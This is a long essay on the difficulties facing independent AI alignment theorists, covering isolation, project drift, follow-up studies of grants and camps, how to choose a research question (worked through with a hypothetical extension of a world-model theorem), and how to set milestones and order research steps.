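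Some people hesitate to show their work to anyone. In 2023, a programmer who hoped to build on John Wentworth's ideas about abstraction worried that a good idea in that area might also help developers make AI more capable. Publishing it could do harm, but funders would want written evidence of ability before they paid for anything. The programmer also wanted to work with someone who knew more mathematics, but did not know whether a grantmaker would support that. Keeping the work secret would make it harder to find such a collaborator.

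Isolation can also result from a project going badly. In *Retrospective*, a former contractor at MIRI describes the months after a project there ended. The contractor wanted to find out whether MIRI was right that only its kind of research had a chance of making AI safe. They planned to read, think, write and talk to lots of people, then stop and reconsider on a firm date at the end of the month. When the date came, the question was still open, and they continued without setting another. Over the next two months, their productivity slowly fell to almost nothing, and they stopped wanting to talk to people because they were embarrassed to have made so little progress.

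The contractor recovered after giving up on the question and applying for any training on offer. During a month-long machine learning course in a shared London office, the contractor worked long days, enjoyed them, and had many conversations. Explaining half-finished ideas to the other participants helped turn those ideas into a research project, and a researcher from another group spent a weekend helping build the first version. The contractor credits both the people in the office and the relief of not having to settle everything at once. Both changed at the same time, so the account can't show which mattered more.

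Abram Demski also had no employer in 2025, but he worked with a group. In the spring he led an AI Safety Camp project with four participants, and its weekly meetings continued after the camp ended. As he reports in *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), two of the participants became coauthors of a paper on trust between agents that he had drafted the year before. That paper treats self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects are certain. A second paper, which Demski called an incremental improvement, instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own reasoning.

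He had money for 2025 and 2026, and he had an agenda from his many years at MIRI that other people wanted to learn. A newcomer can't easily get either advantage. Still, his case shows that a theorist working without an employer can have regular company, at least if their reputation attracts it.

### How a project drifts

*I'm never satisfied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a decade in which the writer threw themselves into one grand plan after another. Six to 18 months into each, they would realize that they could achieve only a small fraction of it, that the reasoning behind it had large holes, and that something else was probably more important. They then spent two to four months reproaching themselves and desperately searching for the next plan. The plans included alignment agendas, but also community building, forecasting and business operations, so the post can't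 show that theory or solitude caused the pattern.

Altair's project, by contrast, grew far beyond its four weeks. In both cases, a long time passed before anything forced the researcher to compare the work with its original purpose. The former MIRI contractor had arranged such a comparison but ignored the answer. In *Cultivating depth and stillness in research*, Andy Matuschak, a researcher outside alignment, writes that he tends to look away from a problem when progress is slow and the next step is unclear. He can then seem busy for weeks without making any progress. He traces part of this to his years in the technology industry, which taught him to expect a faster pace than research allows. Moehn and Altair also have software backgrounds.

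According to Moehn's record, he moved over four years from interruptible learners to a planning algorithm, then to programs for breaking questions into parts, and then to machine learning experiments. He later thought that he had started from scratch each time. The prospect of a job influenced at least two of these choices, so job rejections may have helped to scatter his work.

Changing topics can also be a sensible plan. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (Boris the Brave, 2025) describes a sabbatical its author spent learning about AI safety through independent projects in different fields. He dropped the failures quickly and published what was worth saying about them, including negative results. Some of the other projects produced useful work. The researcher on the two-month trial also switched subfields on purpose, to find one that suited them. Neither case is drift,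 because both researchers set out to try several things. Moehn, by contrast, wanted to get hired and produce results, and he thought he needed to accumulate experience to do that.

A theorist may also become absorbed in puzzles that gradually lose their connection to AI risk. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the human brain might inform the design of safe AI, noticed himself coming close to this. In his 2025 review, *My AGI safety research*, he writes that he finds working things out in neuroscience much easier and more immediately satisfying than using that knowledge to solve the alignment problem. He had spent much of 2024 on neuroscience and thought that more of it would bring diminishing returns, so he turned to alignment directly, which felt like wading through waist-deep mud. For morale, he kept a list of things he had learned since the year before. At the end of 2025 he thought both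 of his main ideas for a solution still had severe problems.

Byrnes reports being tempted to drift, but not that he did. He could easily have told himself that more neuroscience was necessary preparation, and that might have been true. Drift is hard to recognize while working on a project because, in a young field, almost any interesting question might turn out to matter.

Critics make a broader charge of this sort against agent foundations. One LessWrong commenter came to doubt the field's idealized models because researchers had persistently failed to connect them to real systems. *Agent foundations*, the post under discussion, defends research that isn't constantly checked against existing AI. It compares this research to computer science, where people who had a good definition of computation could make progress on important questions without going back to look at physical machines. This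 defense depends on having the right definitions, which agent foundations researchers are still looking for. The post also names two sources of real-world information about agents, a few decades of living and intensive interaction with other researchers, and a theorist who works alone lacks the second.

Researchers can also persuade themselves that convenient work addresses the hard problem when it only addresses a related one. TsviBT warns about choosing questions because they have clean mathematics or a clean experiment, but gives no documented case. Byrnes has some experience of a milder version. Early on, he looked for projects that would both help with AI safety and satisfy an ordinary funder. People had warned him that such compromises were bad, but he concluded that he had still greatly underestimated how bad. He came to think that blogging in small amounts of free time had been far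 more useful than a full-time compromise project would have been.

Researchers can disagree about whether a change of direction is drift. According to Byrnes, practically everyone working on safe AI thinks that many of the others are pursuing projects that would make things worse if they succeeded. So a colleague who tells a theorist to return to the real problem may have a different problem in mind. Whatever their views, an outsider can ask whether the researcher had a reason for changing course and can explain it.

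### What follow-up studies have measured

Nuño Sempere's review of early LTFF grants is the closest thing to a systematic follow-up of people like Moehn. Sempere rated 11 of the 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds at least as successful as expected. He found this success rate disappointing at first, but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Commenters told him the fund had changed a lot by 2021, so the figures may not apply to later grantees.

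We can't learn from the review how many grantees became isolated or drifted. Sempere credited valuable work even when the plan had changed, which was fair but makes it impossible to count the grantees who changed direction. He also kept most of his assessments of individual grants private. Public verdicts might have hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and some of the verdicts might have been wrong because his searches were quick. Because the assessments are private, outsiders can't learn why the unsuccessful projects failed. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review.

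A second follow-up, Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, tracked 101 people from three online camps. The program gives participants the mentors and teammates that Moehn lacked. Of the 101, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project itself. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

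Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 replied, about a tenth of them. The median respondent had been in contact with five other participants since the camp and would have felt comfortable contacting five people. Some had been in contact with 10 to 15. These numbers probably overstate how connected participants are, because people who have stayed in touch are more likely to answer a survey. Seventeen of the 24 were working on AI safety or had a side project in it.

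The camp's organizers commissioned the study, and Arb Research assumed from the start that the camp did participants no harm. The study had no comparison group of similar people who did not attend, and it did not try to judge the quality of anyone's later research. One critic objected that counting new researchers is a poor measure when a few people produce most of the value. The main gap on drift is that nobody compared what participants planned to work on with what they were doing some years later.

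The personal accounts can't fill this gap. People write them when they have something to report, enough confidence to report it, and an audience, so the most isolated researchers are probably missing. Many who quit may never have explained why. Funding can also influence who writes. Demski posted his update mainly because the funding site Manifund reminded him to. Since nobody has tracked comparable theorists with jobs, we can't tell from these accounts how much of the uncertainty comes from being alone and how much from the subject.

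### Comparison with PhD students

Psychologists have studied PhD students much more thoroughly than independent researchers. The two groups live similarly in some ways, with long projects, uncertain results and little money. *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students* lists unpredictable training periods, financial strain and a lack of belonging among the difficulties PhD students face, and a researcher on short grants would recognize all three.

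*Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* combined the results of earlier surveys. Across 16 studies with 23,469 PhD students, an estimated 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression (95% confidence interval 18% to 31%). Across nine studies with 15,626 students, the estimate for anxiety was 17% (12% to 23%). The results varied widely, and about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the averages may not describe any particular group well.

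*Understanding the mental health of doctoral researchers*, a review of 52 articles, found that doctoral researchers reported significantly more stress than the general population. The risk factors with the strongest evidence were isolation and identifying as female. Social support, a good relationship with a supervisor, and viewing the PhD as a process were among the best-established protections. Viewing the work as a process may be harder for someone whose next grant depends on a result.

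Altair and the MIRI contractor describe some feelings that also appear in a study of British postgraduates. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* found that loneliness, impostor thoughts, a sense of failing one's own standards and a lack of closeness with a supervisor were consistently associated with mental health problems. The study did not test what causes what. Loneliness may make people ill, but people who feel ill or ashamed of their progress may also withdraw, as the contractor did.

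The studies of PhD students are a good reason to take isolation seriously as a health risk, but they don't show whether independence makes it worse, and it would be a mistake to apply their percentages to alignment theorists. Most PhD students have a supervisor, a department and several years of funding, so someone who lacks all three may be worse off. But independent researchers chose their own topic and can leave without giving up a degree. Some also mind solitude less than others. Altair, for example, felt little need for status or for other people to understand the work, and considered this an advantage.

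### Drift in organizations and success alone

Researchers with jobs can drift too. *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety community, argues that people at companies building artificial general intelligence engaged in extremely motivated reasoning about the value of their own alignment work. They compared it with an imagined world in which nobody had done the work, which helped them deceive themselves and others about their motives. The essay says the wider community then failed to stop the boundary between making AI safer and making it more capable from gradually eroding, because people were too afraid of criticizing the powerful and too ready to assume good faith.

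These people had colleagues, managers and a large audience, but if the essay is right, hardly anyone stopped them. Employees may share the same incentives and find the same excuses convincing. Independent theorists have less to lose by disagreeing with these employers, although most of their grants and readers come from the same community.

The former MIRI contractor saw a smaller version of this after the London course, while leading a team of four in a mentoring program. In *Retrospective*, the contractor admits to avoiding questions that might have forced the team to throw away a large piece of work. Weeks went into adjusting the same code and repeating similar experiments. Changing course was harder than it would have been alone, because the program required a three-month plan and a finished product, and the contractor wanted to include everyone's work in the final report. The next project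 went better, with a clearer plan and closer attention to the next milestone.

Some researchers who began alone have also done well. Byrnes started blogging about AI safety in 2019, in his spare time while working full-time and raising two young children, and later became an independent researcher. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, has funded his research since August 2022, and he now has a coworker. In 2025, the coworker found a critical mistake in a draft of Byrnes's two posts on human social instincts, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote the whole thing. A reader's persistent skeptical questions led to two other posts. In his 2025 review, Byrnes asks anyone who thinks he should spend his time differently to make their case.

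Wentworth is the other obvious example. When he wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* in 2021, less than three years after leaving his job, he was earning a good living from grants and choosing his own problems. He and Byrnes both kept publishing and found readers early, but we can't tell from two successes how many people did the same and failed.

Even Wentworth's work shows a drawback of developing ideas largely in one person's head. In 2026 a former MIRI employee began working with him full time and found that a few hours of his explanations gave them about a week of material to study. Much of it was background that Wentworth had never properly written down. The colleague planned to write it up, partly because doing so sometimes reveals a missing or slightly wrong piece.

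## Choosing a question

A theorist who works alone can spend a whole grant on a poor question before anyone points it out. Experienced researchers disagree about how to find a good one. Wentworth and TsviBT advise people to work on the field's biggest obstacles, while other advisers think newcomers should start with something small.

Hobbhahn would first ask whether the person wants to do research yet or would rather build skills. He also distinguishes research aimed at an important result from research done mainly for practice, and he rejects the idea that new work is better than replication. The commenter who tried to be original right away learned a lot but became discouraged and put off doing more for a long time.

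### Starting from the hardest problems

Wentworth's starting point is the Hamming questions, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, about the field's most important problems and how to solve them. He thinks newcomers most often go wrong by having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are, or how their own work would help to remove one. His advice and his replies to readers amount to roughly this procedure:

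1. Propose ways to solve alignment and look for the reasons they would fail. The reasons that keep coming back are candidates for the main obstacles.
2. Choose one obstacle and explain how a particular piece of work would help to remove it.
3. List what you know that most people in the field don't, and look for a place where it helps.
4. Study whatever you turn out to be missing, and revise the earlier answers as you learn.

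One reader asked what to do without any unusual knowledge, noting that few alignment researchers know geology but that economics still seemed more useful for agent foundations. Wentworth replied that people who start from the problems and study what seems useful will usually end up knowing different things from one another. He added that anyone studying only machine learning probably hasn't looked at the problems very deeply and should branch out. Another reader planned to spend eight weeks on the problem before applying for a grant. Wentworth thought that was a short time to do anything at all, and suggested 12 to 16 weeks.

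Wentworth's evidence is his own career and a guess about how grantmakers decide. He and Evan Hubinger, a researcher who evaluates grant applications, have very different views of what matters in alignment. They expected to rank proposals differently but mostly agree on which ones to fund, because each would fund a project that made sense on some plausible view. Someone who can answer the Hamming questions can offer such a view. But the two were speculating, and at a time when money was plentiful. Rankings matter much more when a fund can pay for only a few projects.

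A person can also answer the Hamming questions with somebody else's opinions. TsviBT tells researchers to assume that they defer to others on many important questions, find out which ones, and gradually investigate those themselves. A reader could find them by listing the beliefs that led them to a question and marking the ones they have never examined. TsviBT would start early, with the beliefs that most affect what the person goes on to study, because a wrong assumption hides a whole area of possible work for as long as the person holds it.

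A theorist can easily go wrong by challenging whichever assumption comes to mind first, such as one about what alignment means. TsviBT calls this the "Outside the Box" Box. Someone who can't yet explain why other people hold an assumption should probably keep listening to them.

TsviBT recommends reading some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and then not much more. TsviBT thinks the field has failed to state its problems well, so no list of them exists, and a newcomer who wants to answer the Hamming questions first has to work out what the problems are. TsviBT gives no evidence for the advice and doesn't know whether the mentoring helped past mentees.

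Another independent researcher suggests a quicker test of whether someone is ready to choose. The person skims several research agendas and the first pages of some papers, then decides which approach looks most promising and which they could contribute to most. By this test, someone who can't tell the approaches apart is probably not suited to independent research, which requires such judgments every day. That seems too harsh for newcomers, whose judgment can improve with study, but failing the test is a good reason not to apply for a long grant yet.

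### Starting small

Steven Byrnes took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019. He didn't have great qualifications, much knowledge of the field or much time, and he hoped that he might eventually write helpful comments on other people's posts. He began by preparing a short talk that summarized the field for beginners, which he gave once. Byrnes finds it much easier to study a subject when he needs the knowledge for something, and the talk gave him a use for what he was learning.

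He then blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad. He blogged about different ideas for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected him and told him what was missing. The advice was hard to follow in his spare time. Meanwhile, somebody passed the application around, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant. He had kept his job throughout, so the bad ideas took up his free time but didn't reduce his income.

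Byrnes doesn't think his experience contradicts Wentworth. He thinks the warning about obstacles applies to people who want a grant for full-time research, since someone only trying out the field can't be expected to understand it. But he also tells people who would never think of announcing a major contribution not to let Wentworth scare them off.

Some people find that advice about hard problems stops them from working at all. In *Part 2*, a short post about research culture on LessWrong, the user Loppukilpailija describes absorbing the idea that one should sit down and think about how to align a superintelligence. The result was either no work or work with only a loose connection to the danger from AI. Loppukilpailija traces this to several common remarks:

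- Yudkowsky's boast of having figured things out from nothing makes reading other people's work seem unnecessary.
- Complaints about safe, predictable projects that guarantee a paper make a project with clear limits look cowardly.
- Warnings that trial and error won't be enough for alignment discourage people from collecting evidence.
- Advice to focus on the hard part first discourages people from learning from an easier version of the problem.

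Loppukilpailija doesn't claim that anyone intended these effects. Joining an alignment program and watching people there do research changed Loppukilpailija's mind. The researchers there relied heavily on earlier work, made small improvements to it, and used evidence from experiments.

This is one person's experience, and people in a program may choose questions that suit its length. One commenter on *Part 2* pointed out that a theorist can read everything relevant while developing an argument, so nobody has to argue from nothing. If no experiment bears on the problem, switching to a different problem won't solve the original one. Another commenter agreed with the complaint but wanted to keep part of the original advice by asking how to test the hard part first. This is often possible in theoretical work, because a special case can be small enough to finish and still contain the difficulty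 that makes the general problem hard.

Toby Shevlane goes further and tells new researchers to let readers guide them. Shevlane wrote the advice near the end of a PhD in AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI, and called it the "lean startup" approach. Startup founders expect most of their ideas to be bad, so they test cheap versions on customers. Shevlane thinks 80% to 100% of a new researcher's ideas are bad too, and recommends writing down at least ten and asking someone more senior to pick the best few, because people who hear a single idea tend to show polite interest, which reveals little. If a listener becomes absorbed in one puzzle, Shevlane suggests rebuilding the project around it. Shevlane also advises researchers to imagine the strongest result a project could produce and ask whether anyone would care before they start.

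The approach worked for Shevlane at least twice. One day in 2019, Shevlane dropped other work to collect researchers' angry tweets about OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, an early language model. Colleagues were surprisingly excited, and the subject became part of Shevlane's PhD. Shevlane's most successful paper grew in the same way from a casual remark in a meeting. But Shevlane also describes a third project, about controlled access to AI systems, that didn't interest colleagues at first. Shevlane wrote the paper anyway, and people became excited when they saw the draft. A beginner who followed the approach strictly might have dropped the project.

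In the comments, one researcher doubted that this works in a field without a paradigm. Senior people in AI governance can divide a problem and hand out the parts, but that isn't possible in a field where nobody agrees what the problem is. Experts may then steer a student toward a nearby question that they know how to supervise, and after a few years the student comes to prefer it. The commenter thinks this happened in physics, where supervisors told students for decades that the meaning of quantum mechanics was a bad topic, and that much of the foundation of quantum computing could have come sooner without that advice.

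Another commenter thought Shevlane was also right about technical AI safety, and estimated that more than 95% of people starting AI PhDs at Berkeley have bad ideas. They predicted that over 80% of graduates would call their early ideas significantly worse than their later ones, but nobody had surveyed the graduates. Even if the prediction is right, the graduates would be judging with tastes they acquired from their supervisors, which was the first commenter's worry.

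How much interest a theorist's question attracts also depends a great deal on who reads about it, as Alex Altair found with the work on optimization. If people who approach alignment differently aren't interested, that is weak evidence against the question. It is more worrying if the few people who work on the same problem wouldn't use the answer.

### An example: extending the world-model theorem

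Ruth, a hypothetical theorist, has a twelve-month grant. She has a master's degree in computer science and wrote her thesis on finite automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed number of internal states. She wants to extend a theorem about capable agents from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025).

Any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. An observer can reconstruct an approximate model of the environment from the agent's choices alone, even if nobody designed the agent to have one.

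The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the next state follows with some fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

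Suppose an observer wants to know the probability p that pressing a button in a certain room turns on a light. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. If it begins by stepping left, it succeeds if the light comes on at most k times in the next m presses. If it begins by stepping right, it succeeds if the light comes on more than k times. A competent agent will step right when k is small and left when k is large. It switches when k is near mp, the number of times the light should come on, so the observer can find the switch and divide by m. Repeating this for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment, and the error in each probability is at most

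√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.5 and the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate at goals up to depth 101, the estimate is off by at most about 0.075. At depth 10,001, the limit falls to about 0.0075. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model.

Ruth has to decide whether an extension would be worth a year of work. She asks whether it bears on a real bottleneck, whether somebody has already done it, what she knows that others don't, and what would count as an answer.

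**Does the question bear on a bottleneck?** Several proposals for safe AI require an accurate model of the agent and its environment, for example to check a plan before the agent carries it out. Richens and colleagues worry that AI systems will become capable in environments that people can't model, and suggest extracting the model from the agent. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable.

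Ruth sees two reasons for doubt. The observer must describe the goals in terms of states that people already recognize, so the method can't reveal anything only the agent has noticed. The setting may also be too simple. TsviBT gives the example of someone who studies a chess program for a long time before deciding it isn't enough like a mind. That person should then ask whether the same objection applies to everything else that isn't like a mind, which could include an agent in a small world with fixed probabilities. Ruth concludes that the theorem's connection to safety is real but indirect, and that an extension should bring the theorem closer to actual AI systems.

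**Has somebody done it?** The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. Richens and colleagues listed this assumption as a limitation, so Ruth's first idea is to remove it. But many other people read about the same limitation, and a Dovetail fellow had already removed the assumption by February 2026 (Cifuentes, 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*). The extension also covers agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half.

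The proof works because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first step, the agent can wander at random and will eventually press the button often enough. An agent that sees nothing can therefore do as well as any other, as long as it knows which first step gives the better chance. Cifuentes suggests a further project in which goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an agent could be perfect at such goals and know nothing about how the states change, so nobody could recover the true probabilities from its choices. The project is to find out what an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

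Ruth finds other recent papers on related questions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal et al., 2026) showed that agents competent at a limited set of tasks contain partial models. Altair coauthored another 2026 paper, on world models in agents that maximize reward. The theorem is well known and its limitations are obvious, so researchers quickly worked out the most natural extensions.

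**What does she know that others don't?** Ruth knows how to prove that a machine needs at least a certain number of internal states to do a task. She could use this to answer a question about agents with limited memory, which would also build on her thesis. Richard Moehn later regretted changing areas so often that he couldn't build on his earlier work.

In the first version of her question, she asks whether the theorem still holds when the agent has little memory. It does, and no new proof is necessary, because the 2025 theorem covers any agent that meets the standard of competence, including one that reacts only to the current state. The goals in the proof also require hardly any memory. After the first step, the agent only has to keep going back to the room and pressing the button, so it only needs to remember that the first step is over.

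Limited memory makes the standard harder to meet for goals in general. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal deterministic agent without memory does worse than that rate allows on some sufficiently deep goal. They responded by certifying an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time.

Ruth then asks what an agent has to remember, and finds that others have answered much of this too. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that bet on what they will observe next. Suppose an event has at least a 75% chance after one history and at most a 25% chance after another, but the agent's memory is the same after both. The agent has to bet the same way after both, so on average it loses at least a third of the success rate it could have had. If such cases make up 30% of the tests, it loses at least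 10% overall. An agent that loses less than this must remember the difference between the histories.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved a similar result for an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. They tested it in a small maze with a fork, where the controls for up and down were sometimes reversed. An agent without memory reached the right end in 19% of tests, and one that could see its last three steps did so in 88%. On first reaching the fork, no agent's internal state showed whether the controls were reversed. After the agents with memory had tried one branch and come back, their internal state showed this at least 97% of the time.

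These results concern which differences an agent must remember. Ruth could still ask how the size of the agent's memory limits the accuracy of the model that an observer can recover. None of the papers above answers this. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) comes close. It proves that limiting memory to K states makes some error unavoidable, but it measures that error by how much worse the agent's decisions become.

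That doesn't prove the question is open, because engineers and information theorists have long studied machines with finite memory and may have answered it in different terms. Ruth therefore spends two weeks searching their literature before committing to the question. She also writes to Winter Cross, who was due to speak at Dovetail in February 2026 on "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", a title that could describe a closely related result. Borrowing an idea from Shevlane, she sends Cross, Cifuentes and Nayebi five versions of the question and asks which answer they would use. She can't rule out that someone else will answer it first, especially now that AI systems can prove hard theorems.

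If the search turns up nothing, Ruth will work on this version of the question: if an agent with K memory states sees only part of its environment and predicts future observations as well as any such agent could, how far from the truth can its predictions be? An observer can infer a prediction from the agent's choices using a method from Nayebi. The agent chooses between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the observer varies that chance until the agent switches.

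She can solve the easiest case in an afternoon. Suppose the agent has to predict only one event, whose probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, depending on the history. With K memory states, it can give at most K different predictions. Its best strategy is to divide the range into K equal parts and predict the midpoint of each, which gives an average squared error of 1/(12K²). With four states the typical error is about 0.07, and doubling the number of states halves it.

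This is a textbook calculation that leaves out the difficult part. A real agent has to update its memory after every observation, using only what it already remembers. It can safely treat two histories as the same today but need to tell them apart tomorrow. Ruth would accept either of two results as an answer. One is a limit on the error for each K in some reasonable family of environments, with an example showing that the limit can't be much lower. The other is an environment in which extra memory makes no difference until the agent has some minimum number of states. A simulation in which agents with more memory predicted better would not be enough.

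## Setting milestones and deciding when to stop

Hobbhahn describes how he thinks a typical grant for independent research goes. Someone has an exciting idea and writes a proposal, which seems plausible to a funder with general knowledge of the field. The researcher makes some early progress, then hits obstacles that are worse than they first looked. The researcher switches to a narrower project that avoids them, but it is still too ambitious, so they work on a small part of it. That goes fairly well, but the grant is nearly over, and the researcher publishes an unfinished write-up. Readers are kind about the effort, but the researcher is dissatisfied and moves on to other things.

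This is Hobbhahn's guess about what happens by default, not a count of real cases. Projects can also go wrong by growing, as Altair's did when it went from four weeks to a year. Narrowing a question is normal in theoretical work and often improves it. The problem in Hobbhahn's story is that the researcher narrows the question each time to keep the project going, without asking whether the smaller question is still worth answering.

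### A plan and a promised product

To avoid this path, Hobbhahn tells people to write two or three pages before they start, covering the goal, how reaching it would help, the concrete steps and the related research. Hobbhahn then advises asking a more senior person whether the project is worthwhile and whether someone could do it independently.

Hobbhahn also recommends committing at the start to publish a post that answers the research question, even if the answer is that the researcher tried several things and none worked. He knows that some people prefer to explore freely because results are unpredictable, but he finds that promising a product helps him make progress. The promise has to allow for failure, so instead of promising a theorem, a theorist might promise to report whether a certain approach can produce it, which leaves something to publish either way.

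During a project, Hobbhahn regularly asks himself a question that he says is common in grantmaking: "how likely would exploring this avenue further change your final decision?" He often realizes quite early that a project wouldn't be worth the effort even if it succeeded, and drops it. He thinks people often make that decision too late.

### What a theorist can schedule

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT tells theorists to stay with the fundamental questions "for however long it takes." TsviBT also expects that they will have to keep working out how to think about alignment throughout the research. If that is right, nobody can list the steps in advance, and a two-page plan may commit a theorist to concepts that should change.

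In *How I do research* (2019), the alignment researcher Alex Turner objects more specifically to putting ideas into mathematics too early, because the result will only reproduce the researcher's confusion, and writing equations isn't necessarily progress. Turner prefers to think about a problem alone, make as many simplifying assumptions as possible, and remove them later.

Turner's example comes from research on low impact, which asks how an AI system can do its job without large side effects. A standard example is a robot that should cross a room without breaking a vase. Thinking about vases helped Turner understand the problem, but they later turned out to be a distraction. If Turner had made handling the vase correctly a milestone, work on the wrong thing would have counted as progress.

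Turner also recommends ignoring existing work as much as possible at first, arguing that most work in such a young field is confused. This can waste a lot of time on a popular topic. Ruth, the hypothetical theorist, would have spent months on an extension that someone else had already published.

These are good reasons not to promise a theorem every month. A theorist with that target would look for easy theorems, and Altair's year without one would count as empty whatever else it produced. But TsviBT and Turner also recommend work that someone can finish and check. TsviBT tells beginners to break five proposals for safe AI, do something else, and then break some more, including a few of their own. Turner recommends repeatedly breaking a solution, understanding deeply why it broke, and trying again without merely patching it. TsviBT also wants researchers to return to key background questions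 early and often and treat their answers as provisional. A theorist can schedule time for those questions without promising an answer.

Several kinds of milestone are compatible with this advice:

- The theorist tests a definition on cases chosen in advance, some of which it should include and some of which it should exclude.
- The theorist breaks a proposal and can explain the failure in a way that covers other proposals too. TsviBT suggests trying out a sweeping claim, such as that no proposal can work unless it has a certain feature, and then arguing against the claim.
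- Another researcher applies the theorist's explanation to a new example without help. This is much better evidence than a polite reply.

A theorist can also cheat on these by choosing easy cases or proposals that nobody believes in. It helps to take some of the cases and some of the proposals from other people's work.

### Which step to do first

Once a project has definite steps, *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends starting with the one that provides the most information for the time it takes. Most people are tempted to start with the easiest. Steinhardt had made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average, though other changes also contributed.

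A simple version of the idea has an exact solution. Suppose a project has two steps, A and B, which take t_A and t_B weeks and have chances of success p_A and p_B. Both must succeed, neither affects the other's chances, and the theorist finds out whether a step has worked only at the end of it. Any failure ends the project. A theorist who starts with A always spends t_A weeks, and goes on to spend t_B weeks with probability p_A. The average times are:

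A first: t_A + p_A·t_B

B first: t_B + p_B·t_A

Starting with A is quicker on average when the first sum is smaller. Moving the terms around gives

(1 − p_B)·t_A < (1 − p_A)·t_B

and dividing both sides by t_A·t_B gives

(1 − p_A)/t_A > (1 − p_B)/t_B

So the theorist should start with the step that has the larger (1 − p)/t, its chance of failure divided by the time it takes.

The same rule works for a longer list. Swapping two neighboring steps doesn't change the chance of reaching them or of getting past both, so it doesn't affect the time spent on any other step. Swapping two neighbors that are in the wrong order therefore always shortens the average time. This means that sorting the steps by the rule is enough to find the best order, although Steinhardt thought it would require comparing every possible order.

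Suppose a proof needs a one-week check of a small case, with a 60% chance of success, and an eight-week lemma (an intermediate result), with a 90% chance. The project takes 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.8 weeks on average if the theorist starts with the check, and 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.9 weeks if they start with the lemma. The chance that both succeed is 54% either way, so the order only affects how much time the theorist loses when something fails.

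The theorist doesn't need good estimates to see that the check should come first. The check has a 0.4 chance of failure per week, and even a lemma that was certain to fail would have only 1/8, or 0.125.

Steinhardt also considers steps that can fail at any moment, with the same risk in every minute of work. The quantity to compare is then −ln(p)/t, which occasionally gives a different order. Suppose a half-hour task has a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task has a 40% chance. The short task should come first if failures show up only at the end, but the long one should come first, by a small margin, if they can show up at any time. When failures show up only at the end, choosing the wrong order adds an average of six minutes to about four hours of work, so the choice may not matter much when the two formulas disagree.

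### Where the rule fails in theory work

A failed step often doesn't end a theory project. A counterexample to a lemma may show that a definition needs another condition, and it can be a useful result itself. The rule counts all the time spent before a failure as lost, so it undervalues steps that the theorist would learn from whether they succeed or fail.

It can also be hard to tell whether a step has failed. If a theorist has no proof after eight weeks, the lemma may be false, or the proof may need one more idea. Steinhardt points out that an unsuccessful attempt usually tests only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an approach. The theorist therefore has to decide in advance how long to try, which is an input to the formula.

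Steps can also fail together. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they all failed for the same reason, although he had the evidence after a couple of weeks. Someone who had treated the approaches' chances of success as independent would have been far too optimistic. Some steps also have a fixed order, since nobody can prove a lemma about a quantity they haven't defined yet. At the stage Turner describes, when a theorist is still working out what the problem is, there may be no steps to sort.

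Even when the formula doesn't apply, theorists can still follow the general advice and look for an easy way to test the most doubtful part of a plan, such as searching for a counterexample, solving a simplified case or running a simulation. They may be reluctant to do this. In the comments on *[Link] Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, a forum post that shared the essay, one reader wrote that even smart people shy away, often without realizing it, from the part of a project where they would find out they are doing the wrong thing. The reader thought charts of a project's steps were useful, even though the plans themselves rarely survive, because they can help people see where they are fooling themselves.

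### How long a trial should last

A reader of *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* asked how long it would take to get the chance of a grantmaker wrongly rejecting them below 10%. Wentworth suggested a trial of 12 to 16 weeks, but didn't estimate how long it would take to reach 10%. He thought a newcomer would need time to get started and would spend much of a short trial making their approach legible. His main advice was to write up the process rather than the results, because grantmakers are much less likely to reject a good applicant whose thinking they can follow.

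A sixteen-week trial can't show whether someone will eventually do useful work. In *Most people start with the same few bad ideas*, Wentworth guesses from very limited data that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, and sixteen weeks is about 6% of that. He thinks people can go much faster if they actively look for problems with their own plans, and a trial can show whether someone is doing this.

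Wentworth suggests watching how often people switch projects or ideas, because a switch often means they have understood something new. He warns that this measure will stop working if people aim for it. The measure would also have made Richard Moehn look successful, since he changed areas several times. A trial diary should therefore record the reason for each change.

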